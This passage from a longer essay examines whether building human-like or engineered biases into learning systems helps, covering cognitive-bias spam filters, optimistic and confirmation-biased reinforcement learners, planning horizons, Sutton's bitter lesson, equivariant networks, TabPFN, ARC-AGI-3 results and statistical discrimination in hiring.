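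Taniguchi and colleagues used two public collections of messages, one with 33 percent spam and the other with 17 percent, and kept half of each for testing. Their training sets were small. Some had equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, from 40 to 240 of each. Others were 38 or 17 percent spam, or kept one class at 25 or 100 messages while the other grew to 240. They also built an enhanced filter that accounts for each word's share of all the words in a class.

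The enhanced filter had the best overall score for catching spam without flagging legitimate messages. It beat plain naive Bayes, logistic regression, random forests, a small neural network and a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin. The filter with only the human tendencies usually beat plain naive Bayes too. But when it had just 25 spam messages to learn from, it caught less spam as the number of legitimate messages grew. Adding the word-share term, which doesn't come from psychology, fixed this. Taniguchi and colleagues assume that human biases alone are not powerful enough.

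The comparison also favoured the three naive Bayes filters, because the researchers set them to treat spam and legitimate mail as equally likely beforehand and report no similar correction for the other methods. Without such a correction, a method trained on 25 spam and 240 legitimate messages will estimate that nine messages in ten are legitimate, and engineers often counter this by giving the rarer class more weight. Plain naive Bayes, which had equal starting odds but no built-in human biases, didn't miss more spam as legitimate messages accumulated. The equal starting odds therefore probably explain much of the filters' stability.

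Gulati and colleagues nevertheless count this study as a successful use of cognitive biases, along with later work that put the same two tendencies into other classifiers. In one such study, *Self-incremental learning vector quantization with human cognitive biases*, the biased versions beat the unbiased one. The researchers speculate that the biases suit data with features people can understand, such as measurements of iris flowers, but not data such as sonar signals. They also warn that the more strongly biased version may stop learning too early.

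Fabi and Hagendorff give one other explicit example, a 2020 study by Gadzinski and Castello that combined short decision trees with neural networks to judge loan applications. The combined method reduced overconfident predictions, but copied a simple decision rule rather than a cognitive bias.

### Learning more from good news than from bad

With the spam filter, it is hard to separate the human tendencies from smoothing and starting odds. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, allows a cleaner test because researchers can vary one number and leave everything else alone. The standard task is a "two-armed bandit". The learner chooses again and again between two options, each of which pays 1 or 0 with its own unknown probability. It keeps an estimate V of each option's value and updates it after a payout R:

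new V = V + α × (R − V)

The difference R − V is the surprise, and α is the learning rate. An optimistic learner uses a higher rate for good surprises than for bad ones. If the rates are 0.4 and 0.1 and the estimate V is 0.5, a payout of 1 raises V to 0.7, but a payout of 0 lowers it only to 0.45.

The estimate settles where the upward and downward steps balance on average. If the option pays with probability p, and r is the rate for good surprises divided by the rate for bad ones, this happens at

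V = rp / (rp + 1 − p)

| True chances of reward | Equal rates | Optimist (r = 4) | Pessimist (r = 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.10 and 0.20 | 0.31 and 0.50 | 0.03 and 0.06 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.80 and 0.90 | 0.94 and 0.97 | 0.50 and 0.69 |

An optimistic learner, which learns more from gains than from losses, and a pessimistic one, which does the opposite, both misestimate the value of every option. But where rewards are rare, the optimist's estimates nearly double the gap between the options, which makes it easier to keep choosing the better one despite the luck in individual payouts. Where rewards are common, the pessimist has this advantage and the optimist can hardly tell the options apart. Cazé and van der Meer (2010), in *Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes*, compared both with an unbiased learner. The optimist did best when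 the options had reward probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, and the pessimist did best when they were 0.8 and 0.9. Their fuller 2013 study also found that the better bias depends on the reward probabilities.

An engineer therefore has to know roughly how common rewards are to choose between an optimistic and a pessimistic learner. A bank learning which of two groups repays more often, with true rates of 80 and 90 percent, would want a pessimistic learner, even though people tend to learn optimistically in such tasks.

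The stability of the rewards also matters. In the simulations in *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, learning slowly from bad surprises tended to work better in a stable environment. In a changing environment, learning quickly worked better, especially from bad surprises, probably because they come in a run when the better option stops being better. An optimistic learner, which gives less weight to bad surprises, therefore adapts slowly in the changing conditions for which Fabi and Hagendorff recommend human biases.

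### Confirmation bias and noisy choices

When people see the outcomes of both the option they chose and the one they rejected, they learn more from good news about the chosen option and bad news about the rejected one. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) simulated learners with this bias in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, using one learning rate for surprises that confirm the choice and another for those that count against it.

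Suppose the rates are 0.35 and 0.15, both values are 0.5, and the learner picks option 1. If only option 1 pays, the values move to 0.675 and 0.325. If only option 2 pays, the evidence is equally strong in the other direction, but the values move only to 0.425 and 0.575.

Lefebvre and colleagues tested 361 combinations of learning rates in tasks of up to 1,024 rounds, where the chances of reward stayed fixed, reversed or drifted. When choices were noisy, learners with a confirmation bias earned more than the best unbiased learner in every type of environment. In the longest stable tasks, the biased learners earned 1.6, 4.6 and 5.5 percent more than a learner that simply averaged past payouts, as noise increased across three levels. With no noise, the averaging learner earned about 0.2 percent more.

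The noise comes from the rule for choosing, which gives option 1 a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−(V₁ − V₂)/β))

where a higher β makes choices more random. If the true chances are 0.65 and 0.35 and β is 0.1, a learner with accurate estimates picks the better option 95 percent of the time. In one simulation, biased learners came to value the better option at about 0.8. If they undervalued the other by the same amount, at 0.2, they would pick the better option 99.8 percent of the time.

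This is a good explanation of how a bias might help people, whose choices are unavoidably noisy, but a poor reason to build the bias into software. In the formula, doubling the gap between the values has exactly the same effect as halving β, which an engineer can usually set directly. Some learners need random choices to explore, but one that sees both payouts learns about the other option without choosing it.

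A strong confirmation bias can also make a mistake permanent. Take a learner that always picks the option with the higher estimate, and let p₁ and p₂ be the true chances of the better and the worse option. Lefebvre and colleagues show that a false belief can sustain itself once the confirming rate divided by the disconfirming rate exceeds

√[(1/p₂ − 1) / (1/p₁ − 1)]

The limit is 9 for chances of 0.9 and 0.1, so only an extreme bias is dangerous, but it is 1.5 for chances of 0.6 and 0.4. When the options are harder to tell apart, it takes less bias to get stuck on the wrong one.

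When Lefebvre and colleagues simulated an earlier experiment, most participants' learning rates were close to the best ones for their level of noise, which suggests that the bias suits people well in such tasks. But *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, which described that experiment, reports that no particular condition of the task was responsible for the asymmetry, while earlier studies had found that people raise their learning rates when conditions become unstable. It is therefore unclear how far people adjust the bias to their circumstances, and an engineer who copied the average person's learning rates might choose the wrong ones for the task.

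*Ambiguity and confirmation bias in reward learning* proposes another benefit, which doesn't depend on noisy choices. When an outcome is ambiguous, a learner needs its earlier beliefs to interpret it. For example, a doctor who reads a blurred scan should consider how common the disease is. This use of a prior is sound, but it helps only if the prior rests on good evidence.

A group of learners can tolerate more bias than a single learner. Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024), in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, simulated groups whose members saw one another's choices and payouts. In most of their comparisons, the biased agents' learning rate for confirming evidence was three times their rate for disconfirming evidence, and groups with this bias usually earned more than unbiased groups. The exceptions were single learners when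 the chances of reward were 0.6 and 0.4, and groups of fewer than four when the chances were 0.9 and 0.7.

With rewards that common, five unbiased learners ended up choosing the better option with an average probability of 0.84. A threefold bias raised this to 0.95, but a ninefold bias raised it only to 0.87. In groups of two, the ninefold bias lowered the probability from 0.85 to 0.69. The pairs tended to polarise, with one member settling on the better option while the other did badly. Bergerot and colleagues put the best ratio between two and three, except when rewards were rare and stronger bias kept helping.

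These benefits depend on seeing what the rejected option would have yielded, either directly or by observing someone else who chose it. A bank often can't see whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. Unless other lenders share their records, it is in the same position as Cazé and van der Meer's learners, and the right bias depends on how common repayment is.

### Shorter plans and cautious estimates

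Engineers have also arrived at human-like biases by working from the statistics of the problem. One resembles impatience, the preference for immediate over later rewards, which Gulati and colleagues list among the human biases relevant to AI. The discount factor γ in a planning system has a similar effect because it multiplies the value of a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ at 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps 90 percent of its value, and with γ at 0.6 it keeps less than 1 percent.

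*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) examines which discount factor, γ, a system should plan with when it has learned from limited data how its actions change the world. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two possible actions per situation, and scored every plan with a true γ of 0.99. The systems did best when they planned with a much lower γ, below 0.7 on average. The best value rose as the data increased.

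A short horizon helps because it reduces the number of plans that errors in the data can make look best. Such a problem has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible plans. If γ is zero and the immediate rewards are known, only one plan can look best, however the system estimates later consequences. As γ rises, more plans can look best, and near 1 at least 256 can. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in a planner that had an accurate model but could sample only some of the possible futures. Its best planning horizon grew longer as it sampled more of them.

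Choosing γ by cross-validation also gave results close to those of the best fixed value at every amount of data. Because γ sets the strength of this impatience, an engineer can reduce the impatience as the system's knowledge improves.

A second engineered bias concerns optimism about values. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, sets the value of a situation to its highest estimate for any available action. That estimate tends to be too high. If eight actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has an error spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate averages 0.78.

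Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, made this bias adjustable. Their method keeps N estimates for each action, takes the lowest of them, and then picks the highest of these across actions. In the example, the average falls to 0.40 with two estimates per action, −0.06 with four and −0.44 with eight, provided the errors stay the same size. (In practice they grow, because the estimates have to share the data.)

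One experiment compared learning methods on a small problem with two routes. One route ends at once with a reward of 0. The other leads to eight actions whose rewards vary widely around a common average. When that average was 0.1, ordinary Q-learning found the better route fastest, because overestimating the uncertain rewards led it to explore them. Double Q-learning, which underestimates rewards, settled on a worse policy. When the average was −0.1, underestimating helped, and double Q-learning was fastest.

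So the value of optimism again depends on facts about the environment that the learner doesn't know at the start. An adjustable bias is useful only if someone can find a good setting. Lan and colleagues chose N from eight values in their tests on seven games. Engineers must choose N before training, and *Balanced Q-learning* (2021) criticises the method for being highly sensitive to this choice.

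### Does regularisation already copy people?

Fabi and Hagendorff claim that engineers have been building human biases into learning algorithms for years without recognising them. One of their examples is early stopping, which ends training before the model fits its training data as closely as it could. They compare this to people's limited time, and suggest that it leads to average concepts "similar to stereotypes". Another example is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network during training so that the network can't rely too much on any of them. They regard many methods for reducing overfitting as implicit heuristics.

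Dropout and early stopping only loosely resemble human decisions that ignore cues or are cut short. A person using take-the-best ignores some cues when deciding, whereas a network trained with dropout normally uses all its units when making a prediction. Engineers often decide when to stop training by watching the error on set-aside records, but a person who runs out of time doesn't choose when to stop. Neither technique reproduces a known human error such as anchoring.

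If every method that reduces overfitting counts as a cognitive bias, then so do Stein's shrinkage formula and Wilson's penalty on polynomials, which came from mathematics. The advice to build in human biases would then mean only that engineers should regularise their models, and no discovery about human psychology could support or undermine it.

A narrower claim worth testing is that a learning algorithm with a particular human bias predicts better than one with ordinary regularisation, when each is set to its best strength. Fabi and Hagendorff make one suggestion definite enough for such a test, which is to use take-the-best to select a learning algorithm's input features. The spam study would have been a test of this kind if it had included a naive Bayes filter with a well-chosen amount of smoothing.

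### Biases that nobody chose

AI systems also learn human biases that no engineer intended. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which 50 people judged whether sets of faces were more happy or more sad on average. They answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time, although only half of the sets were. An image-recognition network trained on their 5,000 answers then classified 65 percent of new sets as more sad. When trained on the correct answers instead, the network was 96 percent accurate and showed no bias.

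The network thus exaggerated the bias it had learned. One likely reason is that a classifier gives only the more probable answer. If people label a certain kind of ambiguous case sad 53% of the time, a network that predicts their answers as accurately as possible will label it sad every time.

Language models learn from many human judgements, because developers first train them to predict text that people have written and then fine-tune them on examples and ratings of good answers. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 Americans. In dilemmas that set a moral rule against a better overall outcome, the models had a stronger omission bias than the people, meaning that they more often favoured doing nothing.

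A second study, with 474 people, found the same bias and another that the participants did not share. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. If a model answers "no" both to "Should I report my colleague?" and to "Should I stay silent?", its answers don't help the user decide. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from online forum posts.

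Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that the biases probably arise when developers turn a model into a chatbot. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) reached a different conclusion about more than 30 other cognitive biases in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They swapped the fine-tuning data between models and found that models with the same initial training had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Both could be right, since a model may get different biases at different stages, so a developer who finds a bias can't assume it came from the latest round of training.

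Language models also show the asymmetry from the bandit experiments. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, gave models similar tasks in written form. The models learned more from good surprises than from bad ones about the option they had chosen, and the reverse for the option they had rejected. As in people, this asymmetry might help or hurt their decisions, depending on the rewards and how noisy the choices are. Nobody had set its strength for any of the tasks people use these models for.

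The planning horizon in Jiang and colleagues' experiments is a chosen bias with a purpose and a known direction. An engineer can set γ back to 0.99 and see whether the plans get worse. An inherited bias has no such setting, and developers may not know about it until someone designs an experiment to look for it. Either kind of bias may turn out to be useful or wrong for its task, but the fact that people share an inherited bias is no evidence that it suits the system's task.

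Some inherited biases are easy to remove once someone has found them. To remove the bias in judgements of faces, researchers needed only the correct labels. Omission bias is harder to reduce, because moral dilemmas have no agreed answers to train on. Developers would first have to decide how much it matters whether harm comes from acting or from doing nothing. The bias towards answering "no" is easier to deal with, because a model that gives opposite advice on the same dilemma must be wrong at least once.

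## Built-in assumptions when data and computing power grow

The planning systems in Jiang and colleagues' experiments needed a weaker built-in preference for early rewards as their data increased. Many AI researchers expect learning systems to need any assumption that people design into them less in the same way. On this view, helpful biases are a stopgap until more data and faster computers are available.

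### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for this view is a short essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Computing keeps getting cheaper, but Sutton thinks most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed. The essay then makes four observations about the history of AI:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
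2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, such systems stop improving, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which puts ever more computing power into search and learning.

Sutton concludes that engineers should build in only general methods for finding patterns and let the system discover the patterns itself. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

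Sutton especially warns against building in "how we think we think", and Fabi and Hagendorff recommend doing something close to that. Their proposal may still be useful given the second observation, because a bank that has to decide this year gains nothing from a method that will work best in 20 years. Sutton's examples also come from fields where data are easy to get. A program can play chess or Go against itself as often as its engineers like, so computing power produces new training data, which is possible in few other fields.

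### What the error formula predicts

Part of Sutton's case follows from the split of error into bias and variance. Variance usually shrinks as training data accumulate, but the squared bias from a false restriction stays the same. In the earlier loan example, a biased method had a squared bias of 0.0036 and a variance of 0.01, while an unbiased method had a variance of 0.0225. Suppose both variances came from training on 10,000 loans and fall in proportion as the number of loans grows. Leaving out the noise, the errors are:

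| Loans | Biased method | Unbiased method |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0136 | 0.0225 |
| 35,000 | 0.0065 | 0.0064 |
| 100,000 | 0.0046 | 0.0023 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0037 | 0.0002 |

The two methods are about equally accurate at 35,000 loans, and beyond that the restriction does more harm than good.

A true assumption never becomes a handicap as data grows. If the biased method's assumption were correct, its squared bias would be zero and its error for n loans would be 100/n, against 225/n for the flexible method. Both errors shrink towards zero as the bank collects more loans, but the flexible method's error is always 2.25 times as large. The formula therefore supports Sutton's view of false assumptions, but only partly supports his view of true ones. It also leaves out computing power, Sutton's main concern, so the rest has to be tested by experiment.

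### Images without the assumption about neighbouring pixels

Sutton mentions that modern vision systems still build in convolution and certain invariances. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, each with the same weights at every position. This assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern such as an edge means the same thing wherever it appears. These assumptions sharply reduce the number of weights. For a black-and-white image of 224 by 224 pixels, a three-by-three filter has nine weights, whereas a layer with a separate weight for every pair of input and output pixels would need about 2.5 billion.

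In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) removed most of this assumption. Their vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and feeds them to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Every patch can draw on information from every other patch, near or far. At the start of training, the network has no information about how the patches fit together.

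The researchers trained convolutional networks and transformers on collections of 1.3 million, 14 million and 303 million images, then adapted them to smaller tasks. Convolutional networks did better after training on the smallest collection, and transformers overtook them on the larger ones. In a second experiment, they compared a convolutional network and a transformer that needed similar computing power, training each on parts of the largest collection. The transformer was much worse with 9 million images and better with 90 million or more. On the full collection, transformers needed a quarter to half of the computing power to reach the same accuracy.

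The trained transformers had learned some of the assumptions built into convolutional networks. Their internal codes for position were similar for nearby image patches and reflected the patches' rows and columns. Adding convolutional layers in front of the transformer helped slightly when computing power was limited, but made no difference for larger models.

These results fit Sutton's account well, but later work casts doubt on whether convolution holds large systems back. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images and matched the reported accuracy of vision transformers with similar computing budgets. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) had found that how well a network learns symmetries, such as responding consistently when an object shifts, can depend more on its size, the amount of data or the training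 recipe than on its design. With enough images, the assumption about neighbouring pixels seems to make little difference.

### A symmetry that holds exactly

The assumption behind convolution is only roughly true, since the sky is usually at the top of a photograph. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested an assumption that is exactly true. They simulated groups of three to ten rigid objects falling and colliding. A network received the objects' positions at two moments and had to predict their positions at the next. If the whole scene is rotated, including the direction of gravity, the correct prediction rotates with it. An equivariant network has this property built in, so rotating the scene and then predicting gives the same answer as predicting and then rotating. Brehmer and colleagues compared such a network with an ordinary transformer,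 which has to learn the symmetry from examples.

To study the effect of data, the researchers held computing power fixed and varied the number of different examples. With few examples, the equivariant network was far more accurate. But the ordinary transformer caught up when they trained it for thousands of passes on randomly rotated, shifted and mirrored copies of the examples. These copies also introduce the equivariant network's assumption, because an engineer who makes them has already decided that orientation doesn't matter.

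For computing power the result was different. With practically unlimited data, Brehmer and colleagues varied the training budget, C, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The equivariant network's error was about half the ordinary transformer's at every budget, and these curves fitted the results:

ordinary error = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant error = 0.14 / C^0.236

By these figures, the ordinary transformer needs about 13 times as much computing to halve its error, so the symmetry helps a great deal. If the curves held exactly, they would meet at around 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times the largest computing budget in the experiment. But the exponents are too uncertain to show whether the gap closes at all.

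Sutton lists symmetries among the things engineers should not build in, but this experiment is evidence against that advice when a symmetry is exact. The symmetry helps because, unlike anchoring or confirmation bias, it is true of the physics. But the experiment covers only one simulated task, and its measure of computing is idealised. Models with the same nominal budget could differ tenfold in actual training time, partly because software for equivariant networks is less efficient, so a team that pays for computing by the hour might lose all the benefit of building in the symmetry. The developers of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, saw no benefit from an equivariant design and instead trained an ordinary network on transformed copies of the data.

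A built-in symmetry can also make a system more robust to changed conditions. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) describes a learned method for drawing samples from probability distributions. Building in a symmetry of scale made the method somewhat less accurate on the family of problems it was trained on, but better on altered versions. The researchers suspect that the unrestricted version learned the typical scale of its training problems, which no longer applied once the scale changed.

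### Manufacturing the training data

Engineers can also put their assumptions into artificial training data and leave the learning algorithm general. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, did this for tables like the bank's loan records. Their system, TabPFN, learns from invented tables, which a program generates as follows:

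1. It picks the table's general properties at random, such as the number of rows and columns and the difficulty of the problem.
2. It draws a random diagram of causes and effects.
3. For each row, it feeds random numbers into the start of the diagram and calculates everything downstream. Each link applies a randomly chosen rule, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds noise.
4. It selects some of the resulting variables as columns and one as the outcome, then distorts some of the values or leaves gaps.
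5. It hides the outcome in some of the rows.

A transformer then learns to fill in the hidden outcomes. Hollmann and colleagues used about 100 million such tables, and training took two weeks on eight graphics processors. The network's weights stay fixed after training. A bank would enter its old loans with their outcomes and its new applicants without them, and the network would predict the missing outcomes in a single pass. In effect, the network approximates a Bayesian method whose prior is the table generator, so patterns that the generator often produces count as probable before the network receives the bank's data.

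Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real data sets with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On classification tasks, it took 2.8 seconds on average, not counting the two weeks it took to train, and was more accurate than the strongest rivals were after four hours of tuning. With half the training rows, it did as well as the next best method with all of them. This is good evidence that a broad, well-chosen prior can replace a lot of data. However, the decision-tree method CatBoost was better on some of the data sets, and *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) reports a tie on medical records. Hollmann and colleagues also expected other methods to do better than TabPFN on large tables, though a successor released in 2025, TabPFN-2.5, handles up to 50,000 rows.

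Hollmann and colleagues present their work as part of the trend Sutton describes, in which learned methods replace hand-made ones. Their prediction algorithm was learned, but people chose the diagrams, the rules and the noise, and those choices may be wrong for a given bank. Loza and colleagues showed that this risk is real when they tested nine models of this general type and found that none was robust when conditions changed.

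### Transferring a prior into a neural network

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to give a network a particular prior. They worked with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" allows AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. A Bayesian model by Yang and Piantadosi could learn many such languages from a few examples because its prior favours rules with short definitions, but it was too slow for large amounts of real text.

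McCoy and Griffiths wrote down a similar prior and drew languages from it at random, so that simple ones came up most often. For each language, they trained a copy of their network on some of the language's strings and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn that language better. After 25,000 rounds, the network could learn a new language quickly from its starting weights.

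On 56 test languages, an ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian model to do equally well. The network with the new starting weights performed nearly as well as the Bayesian model and took at most five minutes per language, compared with up to seven days. McCoy and Griffiths also trained both networks on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to children. There, the new starting weights lowered perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, only from 19.75 to 19.66. McCoy and Griffiths explain that with so much text, a bias has little effect on what the network learns. In many cases the gain was larger when they used less of the text, though it also depended on the size of the network.

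It's less clear that the network acquired the prior McCoy and Griffiths had written down. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) object that a prior influences learning however long training lasts, while starting weights only determine where learning begins. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the small training sets. When Well and colleagues trained for 55 passes or more, errors on new strings went up.

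They also tested the network on strings of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 examples with at most 16 As each, it had a perfect score on the original measure, which covers only the 25 most frequent strings. But it could tell where a string should end only for strings with up to 38 As, and with 100,000 examples the limit was still only 45. The Bayesian model had learned the rule itself, which works for any length.

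*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) found that this kind of training gives networks useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simplicity. Training on one well-chosen language could help as much as training on 5,000. So McCoy and Griffiths gave their network a helpful bias, but probably not the one they specified. An engineer who uses this method has to test the network well beyond its training examples to find out which bias it has learned.

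### ARC-AGI-3

Sutton's argument has had dramatic support in 2026 from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of small interactive games. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains that players have to discover the rules and the goal of each game by exploring. The designers wanted games that are easy for people and hard for AI, and according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the scoring takes into account how many actions a player needs. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 percent. A few months later, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a record of 1.5 percent. The scores then jumped:

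| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The setups differ in the software around the model, known as a harness. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model in the standard setup carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can build on earlier work. It adds memory but no knowledge of the games, though it does assume that what the model worked out earlier in a game will still be useful later.

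Most of the rise from under 1 percent to 70.3 percent must come from the models, because it happened on the standard setup. The comparison is imperfect, since ARC Prize changed the standard prompt along the way to invite models to keep notes. The added memory raised GPT-6 Astra's score by another 37 points and its successor's by 30. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the memory also cut the cost of testing GPT-6 Astra from $26,000 to $19,000.

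An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gained from the same two features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level on the official setup, while Sol solved all six levels with the features switched on. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, still overstates the case, because even on the standard setup GPT-6 Astra scored about 40 times the record of a few months earlier.

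ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, written in a shorthand of its own. Marcus, who has campaigned for nearly a decade for AI systems that use symbolic models of the world, calls this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But if the behavior emerged from general training, it supports Sutton at least as well, because the system found a useful structure that nobody had programmed. Marcus concedes that little is known about how the system works, so outsiders can't settle which view the result supports.

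Hand-made structure mattered more in the contest for small systems, where entrants have strict limits on computing. ARC Prize (2026) describes the leading entry at the halfway stage, by Tufa Labs, as a small language model that turns the state of the game into Python variables and plays by writing and running code. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team went on to win with 72.56 percent. The contest's conditions differ from those for the large models, so the scores are not directly comparable. But smaller general-purpose models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only 2.82 and 5.81 percent on ARC Prize's results page in October, which suggests that the right structure can make up for much of a difference in size.

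### Where more data will not settle the matter

Many prediction problems will never have as much data as it took to make convolution unnecessary. Hollmann and colleagues report that 76 percent of the data sets on OpenML, a popular site for sharing tables, have fewer than 10,000 rows. In laboratory science, each row may require an experiment. *Fast activity prediction of chemically modified siRNAs via structure-based energy calculations*, a study of short RNA strands, had too few samples to train a large network from scratch, so the researchers compared simpler methods with TabPFN, which is pretrained.

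Assumptions can also be worth building in when a single error would be serious. Suppose a program measures tumours in scans, and the result must not depend on how the patient was lying. A network with that symmetry built in gives the same measurement for every orientation. One that learned the symmetry from rotated copies of scans may fail in rare cases. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* found that networks follow learned symmetries less closely on new images than on their training images. To be 95 percent confident that such failures occur in fewer than one scan in 10,000, a hospital would need about 30,000 test scans with no failures. If the symmetry is exact, building it in makes that test unnecessary.

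For some decisions, no large training set of real cases can exist. A country has a severe banking crisis perhaps a few times in a century, each under different laws and with different kinds of loans. A bank could train a model on a million artificial crises, much as TabPFN was trained on artificial data, or on a billion with a faster computer. The extra crises would reduce the model's variance, but they would not correct its bias if the engineers who wrote the generator had misunderstood how crises start.

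## Who bears the errors of a useful bias

A bias that lowers the average error can still increase the error for particular people. Shrinking the baseball averages reduced the total error but left Roberto Clemente badly underrated. When a bank, an employer or a court uses such a method, the people it misjudges may have grounds for complaint, especially if most of them belong to the same group.

### Two applicants with the same score

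Suppose an employer tests applicants from two groups of equal size. Mean ability is 60 in the first group and 50 in the second. Within each group, half of the variance in scores comes from ability and half from accidents such as lucky guesses. One applicant from each group scores 70.

Suppose two applicants both score 70, one from a group that averages 60 and the other from a group that averages 50. Because a high score is partly luck, the best estimate of each applicant's ability in this example is halfway between their score and their group's average, which is 65 for the first applicant and 60 for the second. No other estimate based on score and group is more accurate on average. But the applicants get different ratings for the same score, and the second would have to score 80 to be rated 65.

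The employer could instead pull both scores towards the overall mean of 55. Two applicants who score 70 would then both get 62.5, so equal scores lead to equal ratings. But people who score 70 have an average ability of 65 in the first group and 60 in the second. At every score, the employer would underrate the first group by an average of 2.5 points and overrate the second by the same amount.

Equal treatment reduces accuracy only slightly here. If the noise has a variance of 100, the raw scores have an expected squared error of 100. Pulling them towards the group means cuts this to 50, and pulling them towards the overall mean cuts it to 56.25, a reduction seven-eighths as large.

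Comparing people with the same ability, instead of the same score, changes who seems wronged. People with a true ability of 70 score 70 on average in either group. An employer who uses group means underrates those in the first group by 5 points on average and those in the second by 10. An employer who uses the overall mean underrates those in both groups by 7.5 points on average.

Statistical discrimination is economists' term for using group averages to make up for missing information about individuals. Edmund Phelps analysed hiring in much these terms in 1972. An employer who cares only about ability, and has no hostility towards any group, still has a reason to do it.

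Statistical discrimination can occur even if the group averages are equal. Suppose both groups average 55, but only a quarter of the variance in the second group's scores is signal. An applicant who scores 75 is then rated 65 in the first group and 60 in the second, while one who scores 35 is rated 45 in the first and 50 in the second. The groups' average ratings are the same, but the strongest members of the second group are at a disadvantage. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) identifies a similar unfairness in linear models when predictions vary more for one group than for another, and concludes that equal average predictions are not enough for fairness.

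Many people object that applicants should be judged as individuals. Taken literally, this would rule out the test too, because the employer trusts a score of 70 only because of how other people with that score turned out. A narrower and more convincing objection is that the applicant earned the 70 but had no part in the results that make up the group's average. The group matters less when the employer has more evidence about the applicant. If the employer averages four such tests, two applicants who average 70 get ratings of 68 and 66, so the gap shrinks from five points to two.

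Removing the group from the data may not remove its influence. If the second group lives mostly in certain districts, a learning algorithm given addresses will move its estimates back towards 65 and 60. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson calls this the proxy problem and argues that people face it too, because discouraging the use of such stand-ins can make judgements less accurate.

Johnson argues that human and machine bias are alike because both arise from induction. As Ratti presents the argument, any reasoner needs assumptions that go beyond the evidence, and Johnson calls these assumptions biases without meaning it as a criticism. Antony's bias paradox starts from the same need. On Johnson's account, a stereotype about a group and a bank's assumption about steady earners have the same structure, since both are used to form expectations about a person from some known facts.

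Such assumptions can share a structure without being equally reasonable. An employer can check how noisy a test is by giving it to the same people twice, but one who never hires from the second group will not find out whether its average has changed.

### Why error rates differ between groups

The employer in the example knew both group means. A learning system has to estimate such things from data, and may do so better for one group than for another. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, applied the split of error into bias, variance and noise to each group separately. The gap between two groups' expected error rates is then

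gap = |(noise₁ − noise₂) + (bias₁ − bias₂) + (variance₁ − variance₂)|

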